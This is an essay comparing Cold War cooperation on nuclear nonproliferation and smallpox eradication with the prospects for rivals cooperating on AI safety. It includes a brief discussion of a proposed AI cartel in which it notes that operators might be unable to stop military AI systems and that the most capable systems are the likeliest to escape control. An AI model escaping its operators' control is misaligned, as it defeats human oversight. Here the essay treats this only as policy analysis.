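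The Soviet Union did not attack. Its premier, Alexei Kosygin, met the Chinese premier at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks began in October. Davydov was a fairly junior diplomat, and his question may have been part of an effort to frighten China into negotiating. No one can therefore say whether the American answer prevented a strike.

China's nuclear program was more dangerous in 1969 than in 1963, when Washington wanted to stop it. But a Soviet attack would have ended Nixon's hopes of an opening to Beijing. Those hopes were also a reason to reject the Soviet proposal of 1970 on provocative attacks.

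### Suppliers and a test site in the Kalahari

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the NPT, so the treaty did not bind it. In 1975 seven exporters of nuclear technology, including both superpowers, met in London to agree on conditions for future sales, and they became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under their first guidelines, a buyer had to promise not to make explosives and had to accept inspection of what it bought. The suppliers also agreed to show restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, because these plants can make material for bombs.

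Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), write that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began for an economic reason, to ensure fair competition among exporters, and took up proliferation concerns later. India's 1974 nuclear test, which prompted the group's formation, makes it doubtful that security came second, but the two motives were hard to separate because a supplier that was alone in insisting on strict conditions would lose contracts to one that didn't. France and West Germany, which were negotiating large sales to Pakistan and Brazil, resisted tougher rules, and the group did not require buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection until 1992.

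On 6 August 1977 the Soviet government told President Carter that its satellites had found South Africa preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. It asked for his help in stopping the test and sent similar messages to Britain, France and West Germany. American intelligence had not known about the site but confirmed it within days. The Western governments pressed South Africa not to go ahead. France, which was building a nuclear power station there, warned of serious consequences. On 23 August Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test a nuclear device, then or later.

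The Soviet Union had the first evidence but little influence in Pretoria, while Western governments had trade and diplomatic ties they could threaten to cut. Moscow also lost nothing by cooperating. Its news agency published the accusation, which embarrassed the West by drawing attention to Western links with the apartheid government. The warning led South Africa to abandon the test site, but the country kept enriching uranium and later built six bombs, which it dismantled around 1990.

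### The case for calling it collusion

In "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (*Journal of Politics*, 2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They call this collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of other states. Each superpower at first saw advantages in helping some of its allies get the bomb, because a nuclear-armed ally could help contain the rival. But France and China became much harder to manage as they acquired nuclear weapons, and each superpower then had more to gain by keeping its allies dependent.

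Coe and Vaynman's article combines two older explanations of the NPT. In the first, the treaty is a grand bargain in which most states willingly renounce the bomb as long as their neighbours do too. In the second, it is a cartel that powerful states impose on weak ones. Coe and Vaynman think the regime needs both elements. Some states will want the bomb whatever others do, so the superpowers have to coerce them, which is feasible only if there are few such states.

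Suppose, using invented numbers, that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 12 to each superpower, and that a superpower loses 2 by helping to force one reluctant state to comply. If the rival superpower offers that state protection or help, the loss rises to 4. The table shows the loss to a superpower that takes part in the enforcement.

| Reluctant states | Acts alone, rival stays out | Acts alone, rival courts the states | Both act and split the cost |
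|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 40 | 80 | 20 |

With five reluctant states, a superpower could reasonably act alone if it were sure that its rival would stay out. But the rival would be tempted to court the states under pressure, and the burden of enforcement would then outweigh the benefit. Collusion removes this risk and divides the burden. With twenty reluctant states, the burden would be too great even with collusion. Enforcement can reduce their number, though, because a state that would build a bomb only if its neighbour did has less reason to build one once it believes that the superpowers will stop the neighbour.

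Coe and Vaynman support their theory with documents on the treaty negotiations and on how the superpowers responded to suspicious nuclear activity. They report that each superpower generally avoided helping states that wanted the bomb. They also found support for the theory's predictions in data they compiled on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty. In a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Coe criticised another account of American policy for neglecting the Soviet role. The Soviet warning about South Africa's test site supports his criticism, because Washington had missed the site.

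### Fear of war and shared norms

The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why the collusion began. He argues in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) that the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States mattered more than trouble with France and China. While America was fairly safe, it could strengthen its allies by sharing nuclear weapons with them. Once both superpowers were vulnerable, they needed to avoid war and stabilise Europe, above all by keeping the bomb from Germany.

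Soviet priorities fit his account well. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said that Indian or Pakistani nuclear weapons would cause no serious international tension, while West German ones would raise the danger of a third world war. The diplomat did fear war, but not from every new nuclear arsenal. A government that worried about nuclear accidents anywhere would have objected to all three arsenals. The Soviet Union objected most strongly to the one that could drag it into a war in Europe and would most have strengthened its rival's alliance.

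A West German bomb would have been a common danger because it could have started a war that neither superpower wanted. Preventing it also preserved the dominance of both, so it is difficult to separate their fear of disaster from their pursuit of advantage. Both motives favored the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which might have been much harder to agree on if they had conflicted.

Other scholars give more weight to norms, meaning shared beliefs about how a responsible state should behave. Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) argues that the treaty helped turn nuclear weapons from a mark of prestige into something many governments would be embarrassed to seek. This helps explain why countries such as Japan and Sweden did not acquire nuclear weapons, with relatively little coercion, and it could be one reason why the grand bargain held. It explains the superpowers' behaviour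 less well, because a norm that applied to everyone would have led American officials to react similarly to each new nuclear state. In the same H-Diplo/ISSF review, a contributor named Sarkar asked why the Chinese and Indian tests alarmed those officials about further proliferation so much more than the British and French tests or Israel's arsenal did.

### Where rivalry won

The superpowers did put pressure on their friends. Bell (2023) notes that the United States coerced or persuaded West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up nuclear programmes. But the United States was more lenient when it badly needed a state's help, as it did Pakistan's after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. The forum by Maddux and Macdonald recounts that Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the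 time being".

The United States treated Israel similarly. It could have made the sale of F-4 fighter aircraft conditional on Israel joining the NPT, but it didn't. In 1969 Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would neither test a nuclear weapon nor declare that it had one. The scholars Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller see this arrangement, and comparable ones with South Africa and Pakistan, as another way of pursuing nonproliferation, because a hidden arsenal is less likely than an open one to lead other states to build their own. They are probably right, but the arrangements also let the United States avoid confronting states it valued.

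The Soviet Union was just as selective. It did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China. Nuti concludes that both superpowers pursued nonproliferation only when nothing more urgent was at stake. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 brief *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the United States, Russia and China is now eroding the whole nonproliferation system.

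### Three conditions for joint action

Cooperation worked best when the target state was much weaker than both superpowers and neither needed it. South Africa in 1977 met both conditions fairly well. China was also weaker in 1963 and 1969, but it was large enough to make an attack dangerous, and each time one superpower valued its relations with China too much to help the other.

Cooperation was also easier because most of the burden fell on other states. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted inspectors. The superpowers were much less willing to restrict themselves, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s despite the promise to negotiate disarmament. The two governments never agreed to attack China, partly because an attack would have exposed them to retaliation and political damage.

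The third condition was that each side could see what it was trying to stop. Each could photograph a desert test site by satellite and show the pictures to a sceptical government. Production plants were harder to judge. Burr and Richelson describe how American analysts mistook a Chinese fuel plant at Baotou for the site of a plutonium reactor, and thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was too small to make material for weapons when it was only months away from doing so. The first Chinese bomb used uranium from Lanzhou, so if the United States had bombed Baotou to prevent it, it would have missed the more urgent target. IAEA inspectors later provided better information about civilian plants, but only where governments let them in.

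### A cartel for AI

Vaynman and Volpe use this history to propose an AI cartel, a group of leading states and companies that would set rules for military AI and enforce them on outsiders. They think ordinary arms control will fail because AI is in a "dead zone", where arms control is hardest because the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and the technology is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces.

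Warships look different from merchant ships, so a rival can count them from outside. Civilian nuclear plants can help make bombs, but they are a small and separate industry. An inspector who visits a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. With AI, the same software might plan deliveries for a shop and coordinate a swarm of drones. To check what it was for, an inspector might need to see the algorithms, the training data and the armed forces' plans for using it. That would expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets, so a state might refuse inspection even if it would gain from mutual restraint.

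The cartel would therefore try to make military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI as a whole. Its members could put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware or require them to show their reasoning in a form people can follow. Members would provide military AI or protection only to outsiders that adopted the same standards. Vaynman and Volpe think that an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would not be enough, because other governments have significant capabilities and private companies do most of the development.

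They expect companies to join for commercial reasons, as they have with other schemes. Certified wood sells at a higher price, and the American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments can also cover some enforcement costs, as customs services do in the scheme that tracks rough diamonds. But some AI companies and governments may think that breaking the rules would transform the balance of power and be worth far more than any premium for keeping them. Timber companies don't expect that kind of gain from selling uncertified wood.

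Vaynman and Volpe recognise this problem and say that a cartel is possible only if a state that cheats cannot keep a secret advantage for long, gains only a limited benefit from it and cannot use a lead in AGI to eliminate its rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* considers the opposite case, in which superintelligence might give its first owner a decisive advantage. If that is right, the proposed cartel would break down when the race was most dangerous. Its audits could also run into the secrecy problem that the cartel was meant to avoid, because a watermark identifies only the systems that a state has chosen to mark. Inspectors would still need to search for the rest.

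Even a successful cartel might do little to prevent loss of control. Operators may be unable to stop a military system even if it is correctly labeled as one. Readable reasoning might help them notice a problem, but the proposal would allow civilian systems to remain opaque, and a company could lose control of those too.

The comparison with the NPT is weakest on who causes the danger. The superpowers policed states that did not yet have the bomb. But the most capable AI systems, which are the most likely to escape control, come from the leading states and companies that would run the cartel. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition is already leading companies and countries to neglect safety and security. The cartel's members would have to restrain themselves and each other, which the nuclear powers largely failed to do under the NPT.

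The nuclear precedent applies better to the danger that advanced AI will help small groups make weapons. James Fearon, another contributor to that volume, considers this a more serious threat than an AI-enabled first strike between great powers. The United States and China are both much stronger than any terrorist group, and terrorists could attack either. The two countries could agree not to let models with dangerous biological or chemical capabilities be released publicly, much as the nuclear suppliers agreed to be careful about selling enrichment plants. But anyone can copy a public model, and copying is much harder to detect than building an enrichment plant. A company that withheld its model might also lose customers to a foreign competitor that released one, so the two governments would have to apply the rule to their companies at the same time.

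## What does cooperation between rivals against epidemics show?

The superpowers did much more of the work themselves when they cooperated against polio and smallpox than when they cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons, where they left most of the sacrifice to other states. Cooperating against disease seemed fairly safe, because a vaccine adds little to a rival's military strength. Yet during the smallpox campaign the Soviet Union was secretly making weapons from the smallpox virus. In 2020, COVID-19 worsened relations between the United States and China.

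### American virus strains and Soviet trials

Polio was spreading in the Soviet Union in the 1950s, with 8.7 cases per 100,000 people in 1955 and 9.4 in 1957 (Hektoen International, 2020). The government founded a polio institute in Moscow under the virologist Mikhail Chumakov and had to choose between two American vaccines. Jonas Salk's vaccine, which the United States licensed in 1955, contained killed virus and had to be injected. Albert Sabin's contained live but weakened virus that a child could swallow, so it was cheaper and faster to give. Sabin had tried it on thirty prisoners in Ohio and needed a much larger trial, but millions of American children were already receiving Salk's vaccine.

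Chumakov and other Soviet virologists visited American laboratories in 1956. Both governments quietly approved, according to Scientific American, although the visitors had to cross the country by train and their hosts were sure that at least one of them worked for the KGB. Sabin went to the Soviet Union that June, after what Distillations describes as two grueling FBI interrogations. He then asked the State Department for permission to ship virus samples. The Department of Defense warned that the materials and research could help the Soviet Union make biological weapons, but the State Department let the exchange go ahead.

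The Soviet government wanted a cheap vaccine in the middle of an epidemic. The American government had less to gain at home, but a Soviet trial would show whether Sabin's vaccine worked, and sharing it gave away little that the government could have kept, because Sabin refused to patent it. The trials began with 20,000 children, according to *Fool’s-gold science*, and grew to 10 million. *Vaccine Diplomacy* says 100 million people under 20 eventually received the vaccine, though another common figure is 77 million.

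Each side had some reason to doubt the other. Opponents of the vaccine argued that it must be dangerous if the Americans did not want to test it on their own people. Chumakov and his wife, also a virologist, gave it to their own sons first. Many American scientists distrusted the Soviet results, so in 1959 the World Health Organization sent Dorothy Horstmann, a virologist from Yale, to examine the trials. Her favourable report helped Sabin's case, and the United States licensed his vaccine in the early 1960s. The Soviet government had also risked its own children's health on the vaccine, which was good evidence that it trusted the vaccine.

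### Soviet vaccine and American money

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the WHO's annual assembly in Minneapolis to eradicate smallpox worldwide. His was the first Soviet delegation to attend in ten years. The Soviet Union had wiped out the disease at home by 1936, according to the historian Erez Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year, many across the borders with Iran and Afghanistan. Zhdanov argued that a world campaign would cost less than vaccinating every country's population indefinitely. His government offered 25 million doses a year of freeze-dried vaccine, which stays usable in hot climates.

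The American delegation showed little enthusiasm for the Soviet smallpox proposal. The United States was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria in which the Soviet Union had no part, and the proposal looked like a Soviet bid to take the lead. The assembly adopted the goal anyway, but the programme had only $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. That May, President Johnson announced that the United States was ready to help end smallpox by 1975. His administration presented such programmes to foreign audiences as a way to rise above the Cold War, but at home one official defended them by arguing that disease and poverty bred communism. Manela notes the paradox that competition for influence in the developing world drew both superpowers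 into a joint campaign.

The WHO began its intensified programme against smallpox in 1967, when the disease was still killing about two million people a year. The American epidemiologist Donald Henderson led the programme, although Soviet officials had wanted a Soviet leader. The United States and the Soviet Union contributed different things to it.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
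| Vaccine | About 1.7 billion of the roughly 2 billion doses used | About 190 million doses |
| Money | Its dues to the WHO | The largest WHO dues, plus $25 million of the programme's $98 million cost |
| Analysis of samples | A laboratory in Moscow | A laboratory in Atlanta |

This division of labour required little trust, because neither superpower had to open a military site or give up a weapon. A laboratory could test Soviet vaccine before anyone used it, and when some of it proved poor, Henderson settled the problem privately with Soviet officials to avoid embarrassing them. Dmitry Venediktov, who led the Soviet delegation, would officially promise vaccine for only one year at a time. If the shipments had stopped, the programme would have suffered badly, but everyone would have noticed, and the people already vaccinated would have stayed protected.

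The WHO also gave the rivals a third party to credit. Manela doubts that either superpower would have given the other credit, and he thinks it helped that senior leaders gave the campaign little attention once they had approved it. The stakes were modest for them. In the late 1960s the United States was spending about $150 million a year to keep smallpox out, much more than the whole international programme cost in a typical year, so it had good reason to pay for eradication even if it cared nothing for relations with Moscow.

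Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, dispute accounts in which the smallpox campaign gained strength only after the Americans joined. They find significant progress between 1958 and 1967 and credit negotiation among many governments. Most of the campaign's more than 150,000 field workers came from the countries where smallpox was spreading. The superpowers' help was probably essential, but they supplied a campaign that others largely carried out, which is easier than running one together. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. An international commission confirmed eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it in May 1980.

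### The weapons programme

The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons in the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) lists smallpox among the diseases it had turned into weapons by the early 1970s. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons. At about the same time, it started a much larger programme that used genetic engineering. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in that programme, claims in his memoir *Biohazard* that it stockpiled dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Nobody has confirmed his figures, because the Russian archives remain closed.

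The Soviet weapons work was linked to the eradication campaign. Some accounts trace the military strain of smallpox to a sample that a Soviet medical team brought back from India in 1967. According to *A day to remember*, Transmissible's tribute to Zhdanov, he later chaired the council that directed the weapons programme, though the tribute does not detail his decisions. Success against the disease also made the weapon more useful, because once eradication allowed countries to stop vaccinating, more of their people would have had no protection. Zilinskas suggests that the Soviet Union could have used smallpox against Americans who had survived a nuclear war.

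Fear of the United States was one reason for the expansion. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and reporters watched its stocks being destroyed, but Soviet officials were unconvinced. When the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American work was continuing.

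American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports on a history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who suggest that American operatives spread false stories of a secret programme. They think the Soviet Union increased anthrax production at least partly because it believed the United States was doing the same.

Fear was only one cause of this apparent spiral. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to promote the new programme, saw that Soviet biology had fallen far behind. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would refuse money for ten medicines but give full support to one weapon. Some generals also hoped for a military advantage. The United States did show restraint, but this neither reassured the Soviet government nor led it to do the same. Observers could see the United States destroy its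 known stocks, but they could not verify that it hadn't moved the work to a university or a company.

The Soviet programme also endangered Soviet citizens. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea. Tucker (2002) reports that ten people caught it and three died, and that officials quarantined the city and vaccinated more than 50,000 people. The first victim had been on a research ship in the Aral Sea, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons on an island. Alan Zelicoff, an American scientist, later concluded that virus from an open-air test had drifted to the ship.

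Zilinskas accepts that explanation but dates the accident to 1972 and counts five deaths. Soviet health officials, who did not know about the tests, had suspected an infection from Afghanistan. Atlas and Clover, in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, called for further investigation. Whatever its source, the outbreak stayed hidden from the outside world for three decades. The Soviet government concealed smallpox cases while supplying a campaign that depended on countries reporting them.

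In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* recounts how international experts later disproved this with autopsy samples that local pathologists had saved. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the weapons programme had existed, but under Vladimir Putin Russian officials have again called it purely defensive.

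### What the cooperation could signal

The Soviet Union still had biological weapons when it donated smallpox vaccine. Americans could not have inferred from the donations whether it had given them up, because governments with and without such weapons both wanted to keep smallpox out and win friends abroad.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a one-third chance that the Soviet government is keeping its promise not to make biological weapons (all numbers here are invented). If an honest government would donate vaccine 90 per cent of the time and a cheating one 80 per cent of the time, a donation raises the official's estimate only from 33 to 36 per cent. An offer to let inspectors visit any laboratory at short notice, which an honest government would make half the time and a cheating one 5 per cent of the time, would raise it from 33 to 83 per cent. In Kydd's terms, only the inspection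 offer is a costly signal.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, because the same equipment can grow microbes for vaccines and for weapons. Zilinskas notes that the Soviet Union often did its offensive and defensive research in the same institutes.

The cooperation did show that the Soviet government wanted to get rid of natural smallpox and could deliver what it promised. It also created some trust between individuals. Venediktov told Henderson that Soviet officials had investigated him and found him honest. But Soviet health officials may have known little about the weapons, and they could not speak for the generals who knew about them. So a government can reliably help fight a common danger while secretly adding to it.

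### China and the United States from SARS to COVID-19

Cooperation between the United States and China on epidemics grew out of China's failure to share information about SARS. Chinese officials hid the extent of the epidemic until April 2003, when a retired military doctor revealed that Beijing had many more cases than the government had admitted. China dismissed its health minister and began to rebuild its disease control system with American help. The two countries' health ministries set up a joint programme on new infectious diseases in 2005, and staff from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) worked in Beijing and helped train Chinese investigators.

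This brought results in 2013, when a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in eastern China. Chinese scientists quickly published its genetic sequence and sent virus samples to laboratories abroad, including the CDC. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, both countries sent medical teams and built facilities in West Africa. They then supported a new disease control agency for the African Union. As with smallpox, they were helping third countries and could each bring their own people and supplies.

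Both governments had reduced this cooperation before COVID-19 appeared. In 2018 the New York Times reported that China had withheld H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC's staff in China had fallen from about 47 to about 14 since President Trump took office in 2017. An American epidemiologist who trained Chinese investigators inside China's disease control agency had left in July 2019, and nobody had replaced her. She might have heard of the Wuhan outbreak sooner than officials in Washington did, but local authorities were slow to inform Beijing, so her presence might have made little difference.

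In January 2020 a Chinese scientist, Zhang Yongzhen, published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus through an Australian colleague. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. The American company Moderna used the sequence to design its vaccine within days. But China did not accept an early American offer to send CDC experts, and only two Americans took part in the WHO's mission to China in February.

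The two governments soon argued over who was to blame. In March a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began to call it the "Chinese virus". At the end of May he announced that the United States would leave the WHO, which he accused of being under Chinese control. Two weeks later Manela discussed smallpox and the need for renewed internationalism in an interview for the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Toynbee Coronavirus Series* (2020). The WHO had given the superpowers neutral ground in the 1960s, but the United States and China were now fighting over it.

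The origin of the virus is still in dispute. International experts who visited Wuhan for the WHO in early 2021 called a laboratory leak extremely unlikely, but China had refused them the raw data on early patients, and the WHO's director-general said that all explanations remained open. That July, China rejected a second investigation that would have included laboratory audits. American intelligence agencies have been divided, and in January 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory leak with low confidence. A WHO advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence suggested an animal source, but said it could not rule out a leak because China had not supplied the information it needed.

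China's refusal proves little by itself. A government hiding a leak would refuse, but so might one that expected its rival to use any data against it. Sverdlovsk gives Americans a reason to suspect a leak, since the Soviet government blamed animals for a laboratory accident there. But governments would have reason to conceal outbreaks like those in Aralsk and Wuhan even if both viruses had come from nature, because an outbreak embarrasses the country where it starts and may lead other countries to close their borders. Early warning therefore depends on honesty from the government with the most to lose by being honest, whereas anyone could test a batch of smallpox vaccine.

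Relations had not recovered by 2026. President Biden kept the United States in the WHO, but Trump ordered a second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025. It took effect a year later. In April 2025 the White House published a web page that presented the laboratory leak as fact, and China issued a report suggesting that the virus might have come from the United States. When the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement that May, China supported it and the United States took no part. China also promised the organisation an extra $500 million over five years.

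### How a disease differs from a technology race

A state gains no advantage over its rival by being the first to fight an epidemic. When it spends money to suppress a disease, it also protects the rival, even if the rival has promised nothing in return, because fewer infected travellers cross the border.

Suppose that helping to fight a disease costs a state 2 and saves each of the two rivals 3. A state then gains 1 by helping even if its rival does nothing, so it should help whatever it expects the rival to do. If helping costs 4 instead, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

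| Outcome for a state | Helping costs 2 | Helping costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| It helps, the rival does not | 1 | −1 |
| Both help | 4 | 2 |
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 |
| It does not help, the rival does | 3 | 3 |

Even in the second case, the state that helps alone loses only 1. In the two-state technology race with a disaster loss of 60, a state that held back alone expected to lose 15, mostly because its rival would probably win the race. A rival that leaves others to fight a disease saves some money but gains no lasting power over them.

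Rival states can still use vaccines to compete for prestige. In August 2020 Russia approved a COVID-19 vaccine after early trials on only 76 people and named it Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite that reached orbit before any American one. Later trials suggested that the vaccine worked well, but the government approved it without that evidence. China and the United States also used vaccines to compete for influence. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the American military had run a secret social media campaign to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines, where many people were dying of COVID-19.

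Publishing a vaccine's design or a virus's genetic sequence helps a rival protect its people, whereas publishing a method for controlling AI systems might also help the rival win the AI race. A state that slows its own AI development makes its rival safer only if the rival doesn't use the time to pull ahead and take the same risks.

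## Why do states suspect a rival's warnings about safety?

A state that wants its rival to slow down too must convince the rival that the danger is real. It may fail because the rival believes the danger is small, or because the rival suspects the warning is a trick to gain time. Better evidence can correct a mistaken belief about the danger, but it is much less likely to persuade a rival that doubts the other state's motives.

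### Different beliefs about the danger

In the earlier two-state example with r at 0.15, suppose a worried state estimates the damage from a disaster, D, at 120, while its unworried rival estimates it at 20.

| Outcome for a state | Worried state (D = 120) | Unworried state (D = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival is restrained | −3 | +7 |
| Both are restrained | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −18 | −3 |
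| It is restrained, the rival races | −21 | −11 |

The unworried state races whatever its rival does. The worried state knows this and races too, because it expects −18 if it races and −21 if it holds back alone. If the worried state is right about the danger, the actual expected payoff is −18 for each state, whereas mutual restraint would have given each 0.

The unworried state prefers racing alone until its estimate of D reaches 90, so evidence that raised the estimate from 20 to 80 would not change its choice. Evidence that raised it above 90 would help only if the worried state also learned of the change.

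The two states could still gain from an agreement without settling their disagreement. Even at D = 20, the unworried state expects −3 if both race, so it would accept mutual restraint if someone could enforce it. It would probably refuse if it were well ahead, because with a four-in-five chance of winning when both race, it would expect +2.1 from the race.

### When a warning is cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff and doesn't commit the speaker to anything. Suppose a state warns an equally strong rival that D is 120, and the rival believes it and holds back. If the speaker is sincere, it holds back too and gets 0 instead of −18. If it privately puts D at 20, it races alone and gets +7 instead of −3. Both kinds of speaker gain from being believed, so both give the warning, and the rival can't use it to tell them apart.

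A state that is behind gains most from a false warning. If it has a one-in-five chance of winning when both race, it expects −8.1 from the race at D = 20, and +7 if it can talk its rival into stopping. It therefore gains 15.1, compared with 10 for a state level with its rival and 4.9 for one with a four-in-five chance. The example leaves out another temptation for a leader, which is to propose that everyone stop where they are and so make its lead permanent.

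The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative, and that it can convey more when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer. President Johnson's hotline message about the *Liberty* was only words, but neither side wanted an accidental war. A state that warns a rival about a technology race is usually asking it to give something up, so the rival has good reason to ask who would benefit.

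### The same proposal from a different author

People may also think less of a proposal simply because an opponent made it. During the Cold War, the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for drastic cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. The researchers described the same plan each time but varied who had supposedly proposed it.

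| Supposed author | Thought the plan even-handed or favourable to the United States |
|---|---|
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Psychologists call this effect reactive devaluation, which Ross (1995) discusses in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*. Some of the drop was reasonable, because a pedestrian who knew little about missiles could assume that Gorbachev would not offer a plan that hurt the Soviet Union. But the plan could still be good for Americans, since cuts can benefit both sides.

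Other experiments suggest that the proposer's identity is only part of the explanation, and that an offer may also lose some of its appeal just by being made. Students at Stanford University rated plans to withdraw the university's investments from South Africa more highly while the plans were hypothetical than after the university had announced one. In a 2002 study, Israelis rated an actual Israeli peace proposal lower when they thought Palestinians had written it, and hawkish Israelis also rated it lower when they thought it came from a dovish Israeli government. So a warning can meet the same resistance from political opponents at home.

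These studies asked people to judge bargains, whereas a warning is a claim about facts, which experts can sometimes check. Governments also have specialists who read the terms more closely than a pedestrian would. The effect is probably strongest when the facts are uncertain and the author's name is the easiest thing to judge by, as is often the case with predictions about advanced AI.

### The Baruch Plan

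The United States made the first major proposal to control nuclear weapons when it was the only country that had them. On 14 June 1946 its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission with a plan for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, beginning with uranium mines. The authority would have inspectors, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, beginning each stage only after the matching part of the control system was working.

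Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The Soviets argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans still had theirs. Even after the last stage, American scientists but not Soviet ones would have known how to build a bomb.

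Americans could read the Soviet proposal just as suspiciously, since it would have disarmed the United States without any reliable way to check on anyone else. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report from that summer, says Gromyko told a closed committee meeting that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. In a speech recorded in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, he also defended the veto, arguing that removing it would undermine the Security Council and contradict the UN Charter. Each government had proposed that the other first give up its main advantage, which was the bomb for the Americans and secrecy for the Soviets.

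American conduct did not help. On 1 July, while the commission was still discussing the plan, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. That month President Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm against it.

However, Moscow might have rejected the Baruch Plan even if it had seen the offer as generous. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, says that Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Stalin also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense to criticise the plan and offer a respectable alternative. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.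 OSTI's *international control*, part of the US Department of Energy's history of the wartime bomb project, reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow was not interested in the plan.

The commission approved the plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but it was never carried out. Fairer terms might have failed too. But the American terms gave Stalin a good public reason to refuse, so his refusal did not show whether he would have accepted a fairer plan. A state that really feared nuclear war and one that only wanted to keep its monopoly could both have proposed what Baruch did.

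### Nuclear winter

In the 1980s, Americans suspected that Soviet warnings about the climate effects of nuclear war were a trick. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks warned that smoke from fires after a nuclear war could darken the sky. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations in *Science* suggesting that the smoke could severely cool the continents, an effect they called nuclear winter. Soviet scientists took up the idea the same year and presented their own models at conferences in the West.

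The suspicion had an obvious basis, because NATO was about to place new American missiles in Western Europe and a frightening prediction might help the protesters who opposed them. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, later claimed that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had created the myth of nuclear winter. According to *Comrade J*, the book based on his account, Soviet scientists falsely claimed to have modelled the effects of a nuclear attack on Germany, and the KGB spread their findings covertly instead of publishing them in a journal. He also said that no one in Moscow ever believed in nuclear winter.

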